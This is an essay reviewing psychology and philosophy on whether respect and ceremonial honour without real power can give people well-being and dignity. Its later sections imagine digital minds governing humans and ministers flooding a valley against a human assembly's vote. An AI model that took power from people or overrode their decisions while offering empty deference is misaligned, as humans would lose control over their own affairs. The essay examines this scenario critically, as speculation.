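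Frédéric Desnard managed general services at Interparfums, a perfume company in Paris, on about €80,000 a year. He said that for several years the company gave him almost nothing to do except errands for its executives, and that he became depressed. He went on long-term sick leave, and the company dismissed him in 2014. Its lawyer asked why, if he had been bored for four years, he had never said so. On 2 June 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that the company had harassed him, and he received about €50,000. The French press treated the case as the first to recognise "bore-out", an illness like burnout but caused by boredom. The ruling established that the company was liable, but it is weaker evidence about what made him ill.

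Japan has had "window-seat" employees since at least the 1970s. Large companies that had promised jobs for life ended up with more middle-aged managers than they could use. They gave the extra managers desks by the window and little to do, but let them keep their rank and salary. Some companies had nowhere else to put them, and others hoped they would resign. In the 2010s, Japanese newspapers reported on harsher "chasing-out rooms" for unwanted staff.

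Japanese managers who are given a desk by the window keep their titles but lose their work. They also lose their colleagues' respect, because everyone in the office knows what the desk means. This makes them poor examples of ceremonial standing. If they are unhappy, the cause might be the contempt, the boredom or both.

Emeritus professors often have no duties either, and many seem to enjoy it. They reached that position the same way as their older colleagues, and their title refers to a career that those colleagues admire. They can carry on with their research or stay at home and garden, whereas Desnard had to turn up to be paid. People can clearly live well without duties, but these cases differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

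### Respect and happiness

In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011, published in a journal in 2012), Anderson, Kraus and colleagues report four studies of how happy respected people are. They compared the respect and admiration people get from those they know, such as friends and colleagues, with income and education. They measured well-being by combining satisfaction with life and how often people felt good or bad emotions.

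In one study of 80 members of 12 student groups, including sororities, students whose status was one standard deviation higher had well-being about 0.35 standard deviations higher. The same difference in family income went with a difference in well-being of only 0.02 standard deviations. But the measure of status included the number of leadership posts a student had held, so it counted some power as respect.

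In a survey of 315 Americans, Anderson and colleagues found that respected people were happier, even after allowing for income, education, sex, ethnicity and extraversion. The link between respect and happiness fell by half, from 0.30 to 0.15, when they also accounted for how much power people felt they had in their groups. When they accounted for how accepted people felt instead, it fell to 0.09, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A survey taken at one time cannot prove causation, but the result suggests that people enjoy respect partly because others listen to them. A queen whose ministers admired but ignored her would miss that part of the benefit, though she might still feel accepted.

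In another of the studies, 116 business students answered the same questions shortly before graduating and nine months later. Their happiness tended to rise if they were more respected at work than they had been among their classmates, and to fall if they were less respected.

The remaining study was an experiment, and its result did not replicate. Anderson and colleagues recruited 228 people and asked about half of them to compare themselves with someone who had either a great deal of respect or none. Those who thought about the person with no respect felt better about their own lives, by 0.57 standard deviations. The other half compared themselves with someone at either the top or the bottom in wealth, education and job status, and well-being did not differ between these two groups. Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a project with 15,305 participants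 in 36 countries and territories, where each experiment was given to about half of the participating groups. FORRT's *The Local-Ladder Effect* lists the outcome as a failed replication, with a difference of −0.04.

Anderson then tried a different method. In *Status and subjective well-being*, Anderson and Hildreth (2024) put 226 students into groups of five and had them rate one another on the basis of invented personality scores. Each student then received a false result that gave their own status in the group as 4 or 6 out of 7, and the typical status of the others as 4 or 6. A second experiment repeated this with 405 students, half of whom first wrote about their most important values. The table gives average well-being, where zero is roughly the average for everyone in the experiment. For the second experiment, it covers only the students who did not write about their values.

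| Own status | Others' status | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

Students were happier when their own status was higher and when other people's was lower. Having less respect than everyone else was by far the worst position, and writing about their values did not help students who were in it.

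The two middle rows matter most for any plan to honour a whole population. Students in groups where everyone had a 6 were hardly happier than students in groups where everyone had a 4, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. If people judge their standing by comparing themselves with their neighbours, honouring all of them equally may do very little. It might do more if humans compared themselves with digital minds instead. Earlier research by Tyler and Blader also gives more support to equal respect, because they found that people's self-esteem depended on being a member in good standing and hardly at all on being above other members.

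These experiments did not fully separate respect from power either. Anderson and Hildreth told the students that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise, so a student rated 6 could also expect to lead.

### Power over others and control of one's own life

Two researchers at New York University compared respect and power more directly, using a long-running survey of 1,658 working Americans. Participants reported how much their colleagues respected them and whether they managed other people, and about nine years later they reported how happy they were. One standard deviation more respect went with about 0.23 standard deviations more well-being, after allowing for social class, age, sex, ethnicity and marriage. Being a manager went with a difference of about 0.02, which could easily be chance. Among 461 working people in Japan, respect again predicted later well-being,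 but after the researchers accounted for respect, being a manager did not.

A yes-or-no question about managing people is a crude measure of power, so the same researchers asked 325 Americans detailed questions about the respect they received and the resources they controlled. Power predicted happiness on its own, but not once they accounted for respect. In a final sample of 250, both predicted well-being. People one standard deviation higher in respect were about 0.38 standard deviations higher in well-being, and the figure for power was about 0.22.

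In these last two samples, people with a lot of respect usually had a lot of power too (correlations of 0.61 and 0.69). Few were like the founder of the bakery, who had a great deal of one and almost none of the other, so the researchers used statistics to estimate the separate effects. Such people may be more common in some places than others. According to *Redefining power in social psychology*, a study of 70 cultures found some in which formal authority brings almost no social status.

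In *The Good Life of the Powerful* (2013), Yona Kifer and colleagues argue that powerful people are happier because they can act on their own wishes and so feel more like themselves. They surveyed over 350 people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Helps You Live the Good Life*. The most powerful were 16% more satisfied with their lives than the least powerful. At work, the gap in job satisfaction was 26%, but power mattered less among friends and romantic partners. In their experiments, making people feel either powerful or authentic raised their well-being.

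The New York researchers object that Kifer and colleagues did not measure respect, so some of the apparent benefit of power may come from the respect that accompanies it. The experiments partly address this objection, but someone who feels powerful may also feel respected.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because power can mean running other people's lives or running one's own. Psychologists compared these meanings in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as freedom from others' influence wanted more of it, but experiencing it as influence over others did not predict wanting it. People's desire for power faded when they gained autonomy but not when they gained influence. *Power and Choice* proposes that power over others and choice in one's own affairs satisfy the same need for control, so someone who lacks one should want the other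 more.

People can also lack influence without losing their independence. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined new data on 298 people with earlier data on 498. People with little influence over others did not generally lack control over their own lives, although those who lacked such control tended to have little influence. This is encouraging for anyone who expects humans to lose their say in government, because it suggests people could still decide how to live.

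But everyone in these studies lived in a society where the law protects much of that independence. An employee with no staff under him still chose his friends, his flat and whether to look for another job. No researcher has taken that sort of control away from people and left them with their colleagues' admiration, and no ethics committee would allow it. The evidence supports the claim that people who run their own lives gain more from respect than from authority over others, but these studies did not test whether respect could replace running their own lives.

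### Akihito, Harry and Puyi

Some royal figures come closer to the missing case. They have received extraordinary deference while other people decided where they could go, whom they could marry or when they could retire. Three of them have described this life in public. Their accounts can show what a person in that position may come to dislike and what they may find worthwhile, but not how most royals feel, since contented royals have little reason to complain in print and each of these men had an audience to persuade.

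Emperor Akihito of Japan, then 82, spoke to the country on television on 8 August 2016. The constitution gives the emperor no powers of government, and the law had no procedure for abdication. He could not openly ask for one without entering politics, so he said he worried that age would stop him from carrying out his duties as a symbol of the state "with my whole being". He also doubted that a regent would solve the problem, because the emperor would still hold a position whose duties he could not perform.

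Akihito took his ceremonial work seriously. He described praying for the people, listening to them and travelling to remote parts of the country, and he thought these duties demanding enough that a frail man should not hold the post. Desnard, by contrast, had a job title but nothing to do that he thought worthwhile. It is hard to know how freely Akihito spoke, since an emperor could hardly have said in public that his role bored him.

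Emperor Akihito of Japan needed Parliament's permission to retire. Most of the public sympathised with him, and in 2017 Parliament passed a law that applied only to him, allowing him to step down in April 2019. He had no power to insist, but on this occasion deference to his wishes changed what happened.

Prince Harry's memoir *Spare* (2023) is much angrier. He describes an "unending Truman Show", after the film about a man who does not know his life is a television programme. He almost never carried money or a house key. As an adult he needed his grandmother's permission to marry, and he asked her whether he could keep his beard for the wedding. He writes warmly about the army, where he had a job and instructors shouted at him as they did at everyone else.

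Harry wrote the book with a professional ghostwriter, during a public quarrel with his family. His aunt, Princess Anne, grew up in the same institution and was still carrying out hundreds of engagements a year in her seventies. She may have a temperament that suits the work, or she may keep her complaints to herself. Harry was also able to leave royal duties in 2020, whereas humans in a world run by digital institutions might have nowhere to go where the arrangement did not apply.

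Puyi grew up in the Forbidden City under the settlement that let him keep his title after the revolution. In his autobiography, *From Emperor to Citizen* (1964), he remembers grown men kneeling to him and eunuchs being flogged on his orders. Yet he could not leave the palace when he liked. His household resisted when he wanted a telephone. In 1923 he tried to run away and found the gates shut. Although he had nearly absolute power over his servants, he had very little over his own life, the reverse of an ordinary employee's position in the psychologists' studies.

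The Japanese later made Puyi head of state in Manchuria, where he had hoped to rule. He writes that he soon found his authority was only a shadow. A Japanese officer supervised him, he approved what others had decided, and he still could not go out when he wanted. He became suspicious and cruel, and had his servants beaten. Unlike Akihito and Harry, who did not ask for a say in government, Puyi badly wanted one, and his title reminded him of what he lacked.

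Puyi began his autobiography as a confession in a Chinese prison for war criminals, and an editor helped him rewrite it for a government that wanted to show that even an emperor could reform. The ending, in which he is a reformed citizen happy to work and vote like other people, is therefore the least reliable part. His account of his boyhood is easier to believe, because his British tutor, Reginald Johnston, also described a lonely boy whom the court kept shut up in the palace.

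## When consultation and praise are felt as condescension

Puyi complained more about the locked gates than about the servants who knelt to him. But people can also resent the respect itself. A manager may ask for opinions he has no intention of using, a teacher may praise a child for something trivial, and a nurse may call an old man "sweetie". All three are polite in form but may leave the other person feeling belittled. English speakers call this condescension, a word that was once a compliment.

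### How the word changed

When "condescend" entered English in the fourteenth century, it meant to give way or to agree. From the early 1600s it also described people of high rank who set their rank aside to be kind to someone below them. Mr Collins, the clergyman in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), praises his patron, Lady Catherine de Bourgh, as "all affability and condescension".

The insulting sense was already developing by then. Grammarphobia's *Lady Catherine's condescension* (2010) traces the word through quotations in the Oxford English Dictionary and cites a 1752 essay by Samuel Johnson in which a man complains that an old friend received him "with all the insolence of condescension". Austen may have had both senses in mind, since Mr Collins is a flatterer and Lady Catherine is rude to nearly everyone.

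Dictionary.com still lists an older sense of *condescension*, "voluntary assumption of equality with a person regarded as inferior", which modern readers can miss. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu wrote gratefully of a bishop's "condescension in directing a Girl in her studies", and a historian of conversation took this as a sign that she thought little of him. Wordsworth (2006), a language columnist for The Spectator, thinks she was thanking him.

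That definition explains how a compliment could become an insult. The old sense works only if both people agree that one of them ranks higher. Someone who thinks they are equals will hear the kindness as a claim to superiority. Grammarphobia attributes the change to more democratic times, which is plausible, although Johnson was writing long before Britain was a democracy. His example is about a visitor and his friend, who had started out in life together before the friend grew rich.

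Humans who had handed over power to digital minds would at first be like Johnson's visitor, because they would remember being in charge. Their great-grandchildren might be more like Mr Collins and welcome the condescension.

Psychologists have studied how people react when they are consulted only for show, praised for very little, or cared for too warmly. All of these studies concern humans dealing with other humans.

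### Speaking after the decision

The son in the family bakery might ask his mother about closing the original shop before he has decided, or he might tell her that it is closing and then listen to what she thinks. In the second case she can't save the shop, but the conversation may still be better than none.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990. They gave students a task with a target for how much work each had to do. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the target. Others could comment only after learning that the target was final. The rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

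Speaking beforehand gave the students some feeling of control, which explains part of its advantage, but control cannot easily explain why speaking afterwards also helped. Lind argues that a hearing shows people that they belong to the group and that their views deserve attention. This fits Tyler and Blader's finding that self-esteem depends on being a member in good standing.

*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports a later pair of experiments in which people appraised their own written work and were promised different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Those who felt their views had been appreciated were more likely to think the process fair. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who already trust a process may assume their views are appreciated.

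Other researchers have found that people who have their say and still get a bad result can end up more resentful than people who never had a say, presumably because speaking raised their hopes. Psychologists now call this the frustration effect, and Robert Folger described it in work that began with an experiment published in 1977. Lind thought such cases were rare.

Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that consultation might be seen as a sham more often in firms than in courts. A judge normally gains nothing from the verdict, but a manager who consults employees has a stake in the outcome and may be using the consultation to win their consent while conceding little. Employees who suspect this will see the procedure as a sham. Cohen's argument was theoretical, and for a long time there was little direct evidence about how sham consultation affects people.

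### Managers who ask and do not listen

Researchers later looked for such evidence at a Dutch healthcare organisation. They used the term "pseudo voice" for a manager asking for opinions that he or she doesn't intend to consider. A textile factory worker had described this to an earlier team, saying that management agreed everything before asking, and then the workers could come along and say what they thought.

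The researchers surveyed 137 employees about how much chance they had to influence decisions, whether their manager used their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees with more opportunity to speak generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who felt more ignored. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict with their colleagues, perhaps because they could not safely take out their frustration on the manager.

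This suggests that an invitation loses its benefit when the manager ignores the answers. That is weaker than a frustration effect, in which the invitation would do more harm than having none. Few of these employees felt ignored. Their average rating for being disregarded was 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey also covered one organisation at one time, so conflict could have made people go quiet.

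Fourteen managers answered some of the same questions and admitted to slightly more disregard than their employees reported, 2.50 on the same scale. The researchers concluded that managers were fooling their staff more often than the staff realised. Fourteen people are too few to establish that, but the possibility matters because an employee who never discovers that a consultation is a sham may be as content as one whose manager listened. The researchers thought a manager could get away with a sham consultation once but not repeatedly.

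### Why the same hearing can please or offend

The students who commented on a final target knew that they could not change it, so they had no reason to feel cheated when it stayed the same. In pseudo voice, the manager pretends that the answer might affect the decision. The king's reading of the government's programme in Parliament is closer to the students' case, because nobody supposes that he wrote it. A minister who asks for the king's advice as though it could change a decision already made is acting more like the manager.

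The more often objections fail, the harder it is to believe that a consultation is honest. Suppose an honest decision-maker changes course after one objection in five and a dishonest one never does. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should revise the probability of honesty as follows.

| Objections ignored in a row | Chance that the consultation is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
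| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% |

A monarch who objected to something once a month would reach the bottom row in under two years.

These numbers depend on how often an honest decision-maker would be persuaded. If an honest one accepted only one objection in a hundred, there would still be a 45% chance that the decision-maker was honest after twenty refusals, so people would learn very little from the outcomes. Humans advising institutions with much better judgement than theirs might be in this position, since even an honest institution would almost never have reason to take their advice.

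Reasons matter more when outcomes reveal so little. Robert Bies and Debra Shapiro found in 1988 that people thought a procedure fairer if they had a say in it, and also if the decision-maker justified the result. The Dutch researchers likewise advised managers to tell employees what had happened to their suggestions, because otherwise employees may suspect the consultation was a sham even when it wasn't. Asquith's letter to George V, for example, explained why ministers could not simply do what the king wanted, so the king got a reply to what he had said even though he lost the argument.

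### Praise that reveals a low opinion

In the 1970s the German psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and his colleagues began to study how praise can suggest a lower opinion of someone's ability. In their standard story, two students do equally well on an easy test, and the teacher praises only the first. Both then fail a difficult test, and the teacher blames only the second. Many readers conclude that the teacher thinks the second student is cleverer.

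*The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) gives the usual explanation. People assume that teachers praise effort, and that effort and ability can make up for each other. So if two students get the same result, people conclude that the one who tried harder must be less able.

Suppose a mark is the sum of ability and effort, and Anna and Ben both get 60. The teacher praises Anna, which suggests he thinks she worked hard. If he puts her effort at 40, he must put her ability at 20. If he thinks Ben put in only 10, he must put Ben's ability at 50. Blame suggests a higher estimate of ability, because a teacher who blames a pupil for failing must think the pupil could have passed.

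Manfred Hofer proposed a simpler explanation in 1985, that the teacher expected little of Anna and was pleasantly surprised by her result. Hofer told his participants that both students had made the same effort, and he still found the effect. Interviews with 79 schoolchildren also support him. The children often said that the praised student must usually do worse, even when they did not yet understand that effort can make up for ability.

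The effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. An analysis of earlier studies found that on average 64% of participants showed it, but the results varied widely between studies. Kaspar and Stelz gave the story to 141 people aged 11 to 96. Only 43% thought the teacher rated the blamed student as more able, while 47% thought the opposite and the rest saw no difference.

Whether people showed the effect depended largely on how they explained the teacher's behaviour. Among those who mentioned only ability, 15 showed the effect and 4 showed the reverse. Among those who thought the teacher simply liked one student more, 17 showed it and 32 showed the reverse. So praise does not always suggest a low opinion, but it can when people are already wondering what the speaker thinks of their ability.

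Kaspar and Stelz also asked people how much they thought the teacher liked each student. On average, people thought he liked the praised student more, and this was true even among those who thought he rated that student as less able. A person whom others like more but think less of is in roughly the position of someone being condescended to.

Most of these experiments asked people to judge a teacher in a story. One study instead followed real students over twelve lessons, in which teachers praised some students but not others for the same answers from memory. Only the students who went without praise came to think better of their own memories. Their opinion of their creativity did not change, which suggests they drew a fairly specific conclusion from what the teacher said.

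The effect is more likely when the teacher knows the students' abilities and is comparing the students with one another, not with their own earlier work. Children under nine do not show it. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a research review, suggests how to avoid the problem. Praise that seems sincere motivates children best when it points to something they can control, supports their independence, sets a standard they can reach and does not rely too heavily on comparisons with others.

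The surprise award for school attendance seems to have backfired for a similar reason. If digital institutions congratulated a human for an analysis that any digital mind could do in a second, the human might take the praise as a sign of low expectations.

### Praise instead of a good position

A superior can also reveal a low opinion of someone by praising them while giving the valuable things to others. In the first of two experiments published in 2005, psychologists put men in charge of mixed-sex groups in fields associated with men. The men who stereotyped their female subordinates and focused on their supposed weaknesses gave them few valued resources but a lot of praise.

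The second experiment examined the effect on subordinates. Each participant received a message from a male leader, who either praised them warmly or did not, and who assigned them a position that either let them earn money or did not. Participants who were praised warmly but assigned a position with no chance to earn money were angry. The men among them then did better on a set of reasoning problems, while the women did worse.

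The praise may have made the bad position harder to accept. Without it, people given the worse position could suppose that the leader thought little of their work and might think better of it next time. If they were told their work was excellent, they had to find another explanation, and for women in a field where people expect men to excel, sexism was an obvious one.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether women did worse because they felt they had no control over what happened next. Every participant in the new experiments received praise and a position that earned nothing. In the first experiment, with 113 students, the leader either reconsidered the positions before each round or fixed them at the start. Men outscored women by a statistically reliable margin only when the leader might reconsider. In the second, with 132 students, women did better when a different man made the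 decision in each round than when the same man made all of them.

The researchers took this as support for their explanation, but it is weak support. The effect of the leader's behaviour did not differ reliably between men and women in either experiment. Because everyone in the new experiments received the patronising treatment, those experiments could not show whether it had caused the gap in scores. The men had also expected to do better before any leader wrote to them.

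The explanation draws on "stereotype threat", the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. That idea has since come into doubt. In a preregistered experiment with more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, published in 2018, Paulette Flore and colleagues found no such effect on girls' mathematics scores. The finding of anger in the 2005 experiment does not depend on stereotype threat, so it is more secure than the claim about performance, but it also needs independent replication.

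Honours without power partly resemble this arrangement, with the honours corresponding to the praise and the authority to decide corresponding to the position that pays. The departing hereditary peers, for example, got the government's thanks but lost their seats. But the students had put effort into a contest they wanted to win. A person who never wanted to govern might accept an honour without feeling denied anything.

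### Elderspeak

A nurse helping an old woman dress may tell her in a high, sing-song voice that "we" are going to put on "our" sweater. Researchers call this elderspeak. Like baby talk, it combines pet names, "we" in place of "you", short sentences and an exaggerated tone. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) cites research that found it in about two out of three nursing-home conversations. Speakers mostly want to be warm or to make themselves understood.

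Most recipients who could give an opinion disliked elderspeak. In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* (Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues, 2026), 45 patients in a German hospital, whose average age was about 82, watched two videos of the same nursing care scenes. The nurse spoke normally in one and used elderspeak in the other. Forty patients preferred normal speech, four had no preference, and one preferred elderspeak. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with the statement "I feel treated disrespectfully" was 1.2 for normal speech and 4.0 for elderspeak.

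Nurses may intend elderspeak to sound affectionate, but several patients called it cold, and many found the nurse who spoke more plainly friendly. One said, "I am at an age where I want to be addressed formally." That patient expected age to bring a higher rank, as it traditionally does, and objected to being addressed as if old age were a return to childhood.

Some patients made exceptions. One said a nurse could call a patient "my dear" only after they had known each other for a long time. The patient who preferred elderspeak said the reason was trust in the nurse. Others said people in the region often call each other "my dear" anyway. So the same words could sound friendly when the patient did not doubt the speaker's respect.

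Friedland and colleagues left out patients with dementia, who probably hear the most elderspeak and may be unable to complain about it, though they can resist care. Williams, Herman and Gajewski studied recordings of nursing-home staff washing and dressing residents with dementia. The probability that a resident would resist was 55% after elderspeak and 26% after normal adult talk. The study had only 20 residents, according to HealthDay, so these figures are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 44% to 66% for elderspeak and 12% to 44% for normal talk. HealthDay also gives a figure of 36% when staff said nothing, which suggests that silence may have been better than elderspeak.

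In this analysis, elderspeak came before the resistance, so the resistance did not simply prompt it. But staff may use more elderspeak with residents they already find difficult. Researchers cannot easily separate these explanations by observing ordinary care, particularly where everyone talks this way. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, recorded 88 episodes of care in an American hospital and heard at least some elderspeak in 85 of them. Patients rejected care in about half.

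A randomised trial gives better evidence. In *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017), Williams, Perkhounkova and Herman assigned 13 nursing homes either to train their staff to avoid elderspeak or to serve as a comparison. They filmed 42 pairs of staff and residents before the training, after it, or both. The training reduced elderspeak, and residents resisted less when the staff member caring for them had reduced their elderspeak more. Only the first result comes directly from the random assignment, and staff who changed the most may also have become more patient in other ways.

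Simplified speech is not always an insult. Shaw, Gordon and Williams (2020), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles and found that researchers disagree about whether it helps old people understand, partly because they define it differently. García argues that shorter sentences and repetition can help people follow instructions, while an exaggerated tone contributes most to the impression of talking to a child. When they are combined, the listener may take even a helpful short sentence as a sign that the speaker thinks they are incapable. García also thinks the right balance changes as dementia advances, because a tone that offends someone in the early stages may later help hold their attention.

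If García is right, a more capable party can make allowances for a less capable one without condescending, as long as the allowances fit what the person needs. A digital institution might have to simplify a complicated decision a great deal before a human could follow it, but the human would probably mind the simplification less than being spoken to in a soothing voice.

Elderspeak can also include false consultation. *Words and Language Matter*, an article on how health workers talk to older people, gives the example of a doctor asking, "You don't want CPR? Do you?" The "Do you?" sounds like a request for the patient's view, but it pressures the patient to agree. This pretence could do far more harm than hurting the patient's pride, because the decision is about whether anyone will try to restart their heart.

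### When people welcome symbolic respect

| People tend to accept it when | They tend to resent it when | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that the decision is final | Someone pretends that their view could change it | Lind, Kanfer and Earley; the survey of Dutch healthcare staff | The experiment did not test pretence, and the survey covered one organisation |
| They get reasons for the decision | Their objections fail repeatedly without explanation | Bies and Shapiro on reasons; Folger on frustration | Frustration effects appear to be less common than the benefits of a hearing |
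| They take praise as a sign of liking | They take it as a verdict on their ability | Kaspar and Stelz | Fewer than half of the participants showed the effect |
| The praise comes with a position they value | The praise comes with a worse position | The 2005 experiments with male leaders | The follow-up had no group that escaped patronising treatment |
| They know and trust the speaker | A stranger assumes familiarity | Friedland and colleagues | The patients judged videos, and only some of them raised the point |
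| Allowances match a real need | A childish tone implies general incapacity | García | Studies disagree about which features help |

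## Whether deference without power can give dignity

People can be wrong about whether others respect them. A patient may hear "my dear" as an insult when the nurse means no disrespect, and an employee may enjoy being consulted without realizing that the consultation is a sham. Philosophers who have tried to define respect disagree about how much of it could survive a loss of power.

Suppose that digital minds govern a country far better than humans could. The humans elect an assembly of 300 members. Ministers bow when they enter its chamber, call it sovereign and consult it on every important plan before acting. The assembly debates each plan and votes on it, but the vote doesn't bind the government. When the ministers propose to flood a valley to make a reservoir, the assembly votes against the plan by 212 to 88. The ministers bow and thank the members for their wisdom, but they flood the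 valley anyway.

### High rank for everyone

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) argues that the modern sense of dignity grew out of the older sense of dignity as rank and still depends on it.

1. The old dignity of rank consisted of particular rights and a claim to deference.
2. Modern law has extended many of these rights to everyone.
3. Human dignity is therefore a high rank that all people now hold equally.

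For example, people once saw an attack on a prince as a kind of sacrilege, and Waldron thinks we now see an attack on anyone's body in a similar way. Chivalry might protect a captured knight while his captors slaughtered the common soldiers, but the Geneva Conventions forbid humiliating any prisoner. Waldron borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's image of a society with a single, very high caste.

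If dignity is a rank, the ceremonies of rank matter. Judges wear gowns, people address them formally, and courts punish contempt. Poland's constitution requires judges' pay to match the dignity of their office. But Waldron says these things "do not exhaust the status of a judge", which also depends on her role, powers and responsibilities. A judge who kept her gown but whose verdicts officials always ignored would hardly be a judge any more, and the assembly is in much the same position.

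Waldron also mentions the nobleman's right to a voice in great affairs of state, which has become everyone's right to vote. The American judge Learned Hand imagined living under "Platonic guardians", wise rulers whom nobody had elected. He knew that his own vote determined nothing, but he would have missed the feeling of taking part in a common venture. Waldron prefers this attitude to the complaint that one vote among tens of millions is meaningless.

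A single vote in an ordinary election has little effect because millions of people share the decision, but together they choose the government. In the imagined country, even a unanimous vote of the assembly would have no more effect than one member's vote, so the assembly might only seem to give its voters that feeling.

Waldron finds dignity in other parts of the law too. Legal systems mostly rely on people to understand rules and apply them to their own conduct, instead of driving them like cattle. Courts listen to both sides and must answer their arguments when giving reasons. Digital courts could treat humans this way even if humans made none of the laws. So Waldron's account allows humans a good deal of dignity as people who live under the law, but it gives little support to the assembly.

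Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, separates two things people call respect. A driver respects the speed limit by observing it, while someone who treats another person respectfully expresses a high opinion of them. Rosen thinks that insults and degrading treatment are real harms, but not the most fundamental ones. He points out that the worst thing the Nazis did to the Jews was to murder them, not to humiliate them. If he is right, the government's bows matter less than whether it observes humans' rights.

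Rosen also shows how easily talk of dignity can make subordination sound attractive. In 1880 Pope Leo XIII wrote that a wife must obey her husband as a companion and not as a servant, so that her obedience would lack neither honour nor dignity. Rosen comments that this gives value to the obedience without raising the wife's status. The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, adopted in 1990, affirms women's equal dignity but not their equal rights. A constitution that praised the dignity of a human assembly but gave it no powers would deserve suspicion for the same reason.

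### Confucian reverence

Confucius thought the worth of reverence did not depend on power. In passage 2.7 of the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, a disciple asks how a good son or daughter behaves. Confucius replies that people nowadays think feeding their parents is enough, but they feed their dogs and horses too, and without reverence he sees no difference between caring for parents and caring for animals.

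Confucius argued that parents deserve reverence as well as the material care that people also give to animals. This applies even to parents who have no power. When an old woman depends on her son for every meal, his manner still determines whether he is looking after a mother or only keeping her alive. Digital minds that only kept humans comfortable would be treating them as Confucius's contemporaries treated their dogs. On this view, the bows in the assembly could make a real difference to human dignity.

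Confucius also defended a ritual that had lost its purpose. His disciple Zigong wanted to stop sacrificing a sheep at a monthly ceremony that, according to later commentators, the ruler no longer attended. Confucius told him, "You love the sheep, but I love the ritual." One traditional explanation is that people who still saw the sheep would remember the ceremony and might one day restore it. An assembly without power could likewise keep humans in the habit of debate in case they needed it again.

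However, the Confucian argument supports the imagined government less than it first appears to. Reverence is an attitude, and Confucius disliked people who went through a ritual without it. A reverent child also gives weight to what the parents want. In passage 4.18, Confucius says that a child who thinks the parents are mistaken should object gently. If the parents do not change their minds, the child should remain reverent and, on the usual reading, not go against them. But the ministers went against the assembly. They might reply that a good ruler has to decide for the people, but in that relationship Confucius expected the people to revere the ruler.

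### Demands and reasons

Suppose a man on a train is standing on your foot. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks you can demand that he move, because you have the authority to decide who stands on your foot. Darwall considers this more basic than telling the man that pain is bad or appealing to his sympathy. The man respects you by moving and, usually, by apologising. Darwall calls this kind of respect second-personal because it depends on what one person can demand of another.

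On Darwall's view, people honour someone's rank by deferring to it, but respect one another as persons by holding each other accountable (Stern 2014, *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*). Darwall told Marshall in *from the second person* that honour creates rank through "a kind of social drama", in which someone presents himself as important and is important for as long as other people play along.

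1. To respect people as persons is to accept that they can make demands on you.
2. You show this by doing what they demand or, if you think the demand is unjustified, by telling them why.
3. A bow does neither.
4. Someone who only bows is therefore honouring people without respecting them as persons.

The second premise does not require the government to obey. van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, adopt Darwall's approach and say that sincerely justifying a refusal can be as respectful as complying. If the ministers had considered the members' alternatives and explained that two cities would run out of water within nine years without the reservoir, they would have respected the members even though they flooded the valley. Instead, they praised the members' wisdom and did not respond to anything the members had said.

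Darwall does not think that knowledge alone gives anyone authority over other people, so on his view the government could not claim authority just because it knows best. In an example that Stern repeats, an expert in Chinese cooking tells you how to prepare a meal. You would cook better if you did as she said, but she has no right to insist on it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, by contrast, thinks people normally have legitimate authority over you if you would act better by following their directions than by using your own judgement. A far more capable government could often meet that condition.

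Darwall's account also implies that no ceremony could confer this kind of dignity. On his view, moral obligations depend on the demands people are entitled to make, not on whether they can enforce them. Slave owners were obliged to free their slaves even where the slaves could not force them to. Humans would likewise have this dignity whether or not anyone bowed to them, and the government could only respect or ignore it.

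Humphries (2021) argues that respect is largely a matter of people's social standing, and not merely of how others regard them. If the ministers explained themselves to the assembly only as a favour, they could stop whenever they liked. The members' standing would be more secure if they had a right to an explanation and somewhere to complain when they did not get one.

### Recognition from someone whose opinion counts

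In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes a fight between two people who each want the other to recognise them as free. Each risks his life to show that he values this recognition more than survival. If one dies, nobody is left to recognise the winner. The fight can also end with one surrendering and becoming the other's slave.

In Hegel's account, victory over the slave disappoints the master because he does not regard the slave as a free and competent judge, so the slave's recognition is not worth much to him (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Recognition*, 2013). Hegel concludes that recognition satisfies people only when it is mutual, and that a system of rights has to secure it for both sides.

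In the imagined country, the assembly has the master's title, but the ministers have the power. If humans built the ministers so that they could not help bowing, the assembly's members get the kind of recognition that the master got from his slave. If the ministers bow freely, their respect may mean something, but only to members who consider them fit to judge, and not to those who regard them as clever appliances.

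Deference from digital minds may be hard to make both permanent and meaningful. Humans could try to build it in, as proposals to train reverence into AI suggest, but it might then be worth little. If humans instead let the AIs decide whether to defer, the AIs could later stop. Training may not make deference worthless, though, since parents train their children to be polite and many of the children grow up to mean it. Its worth seems to depend on whether those who were trained could have thought about it and rejected it.

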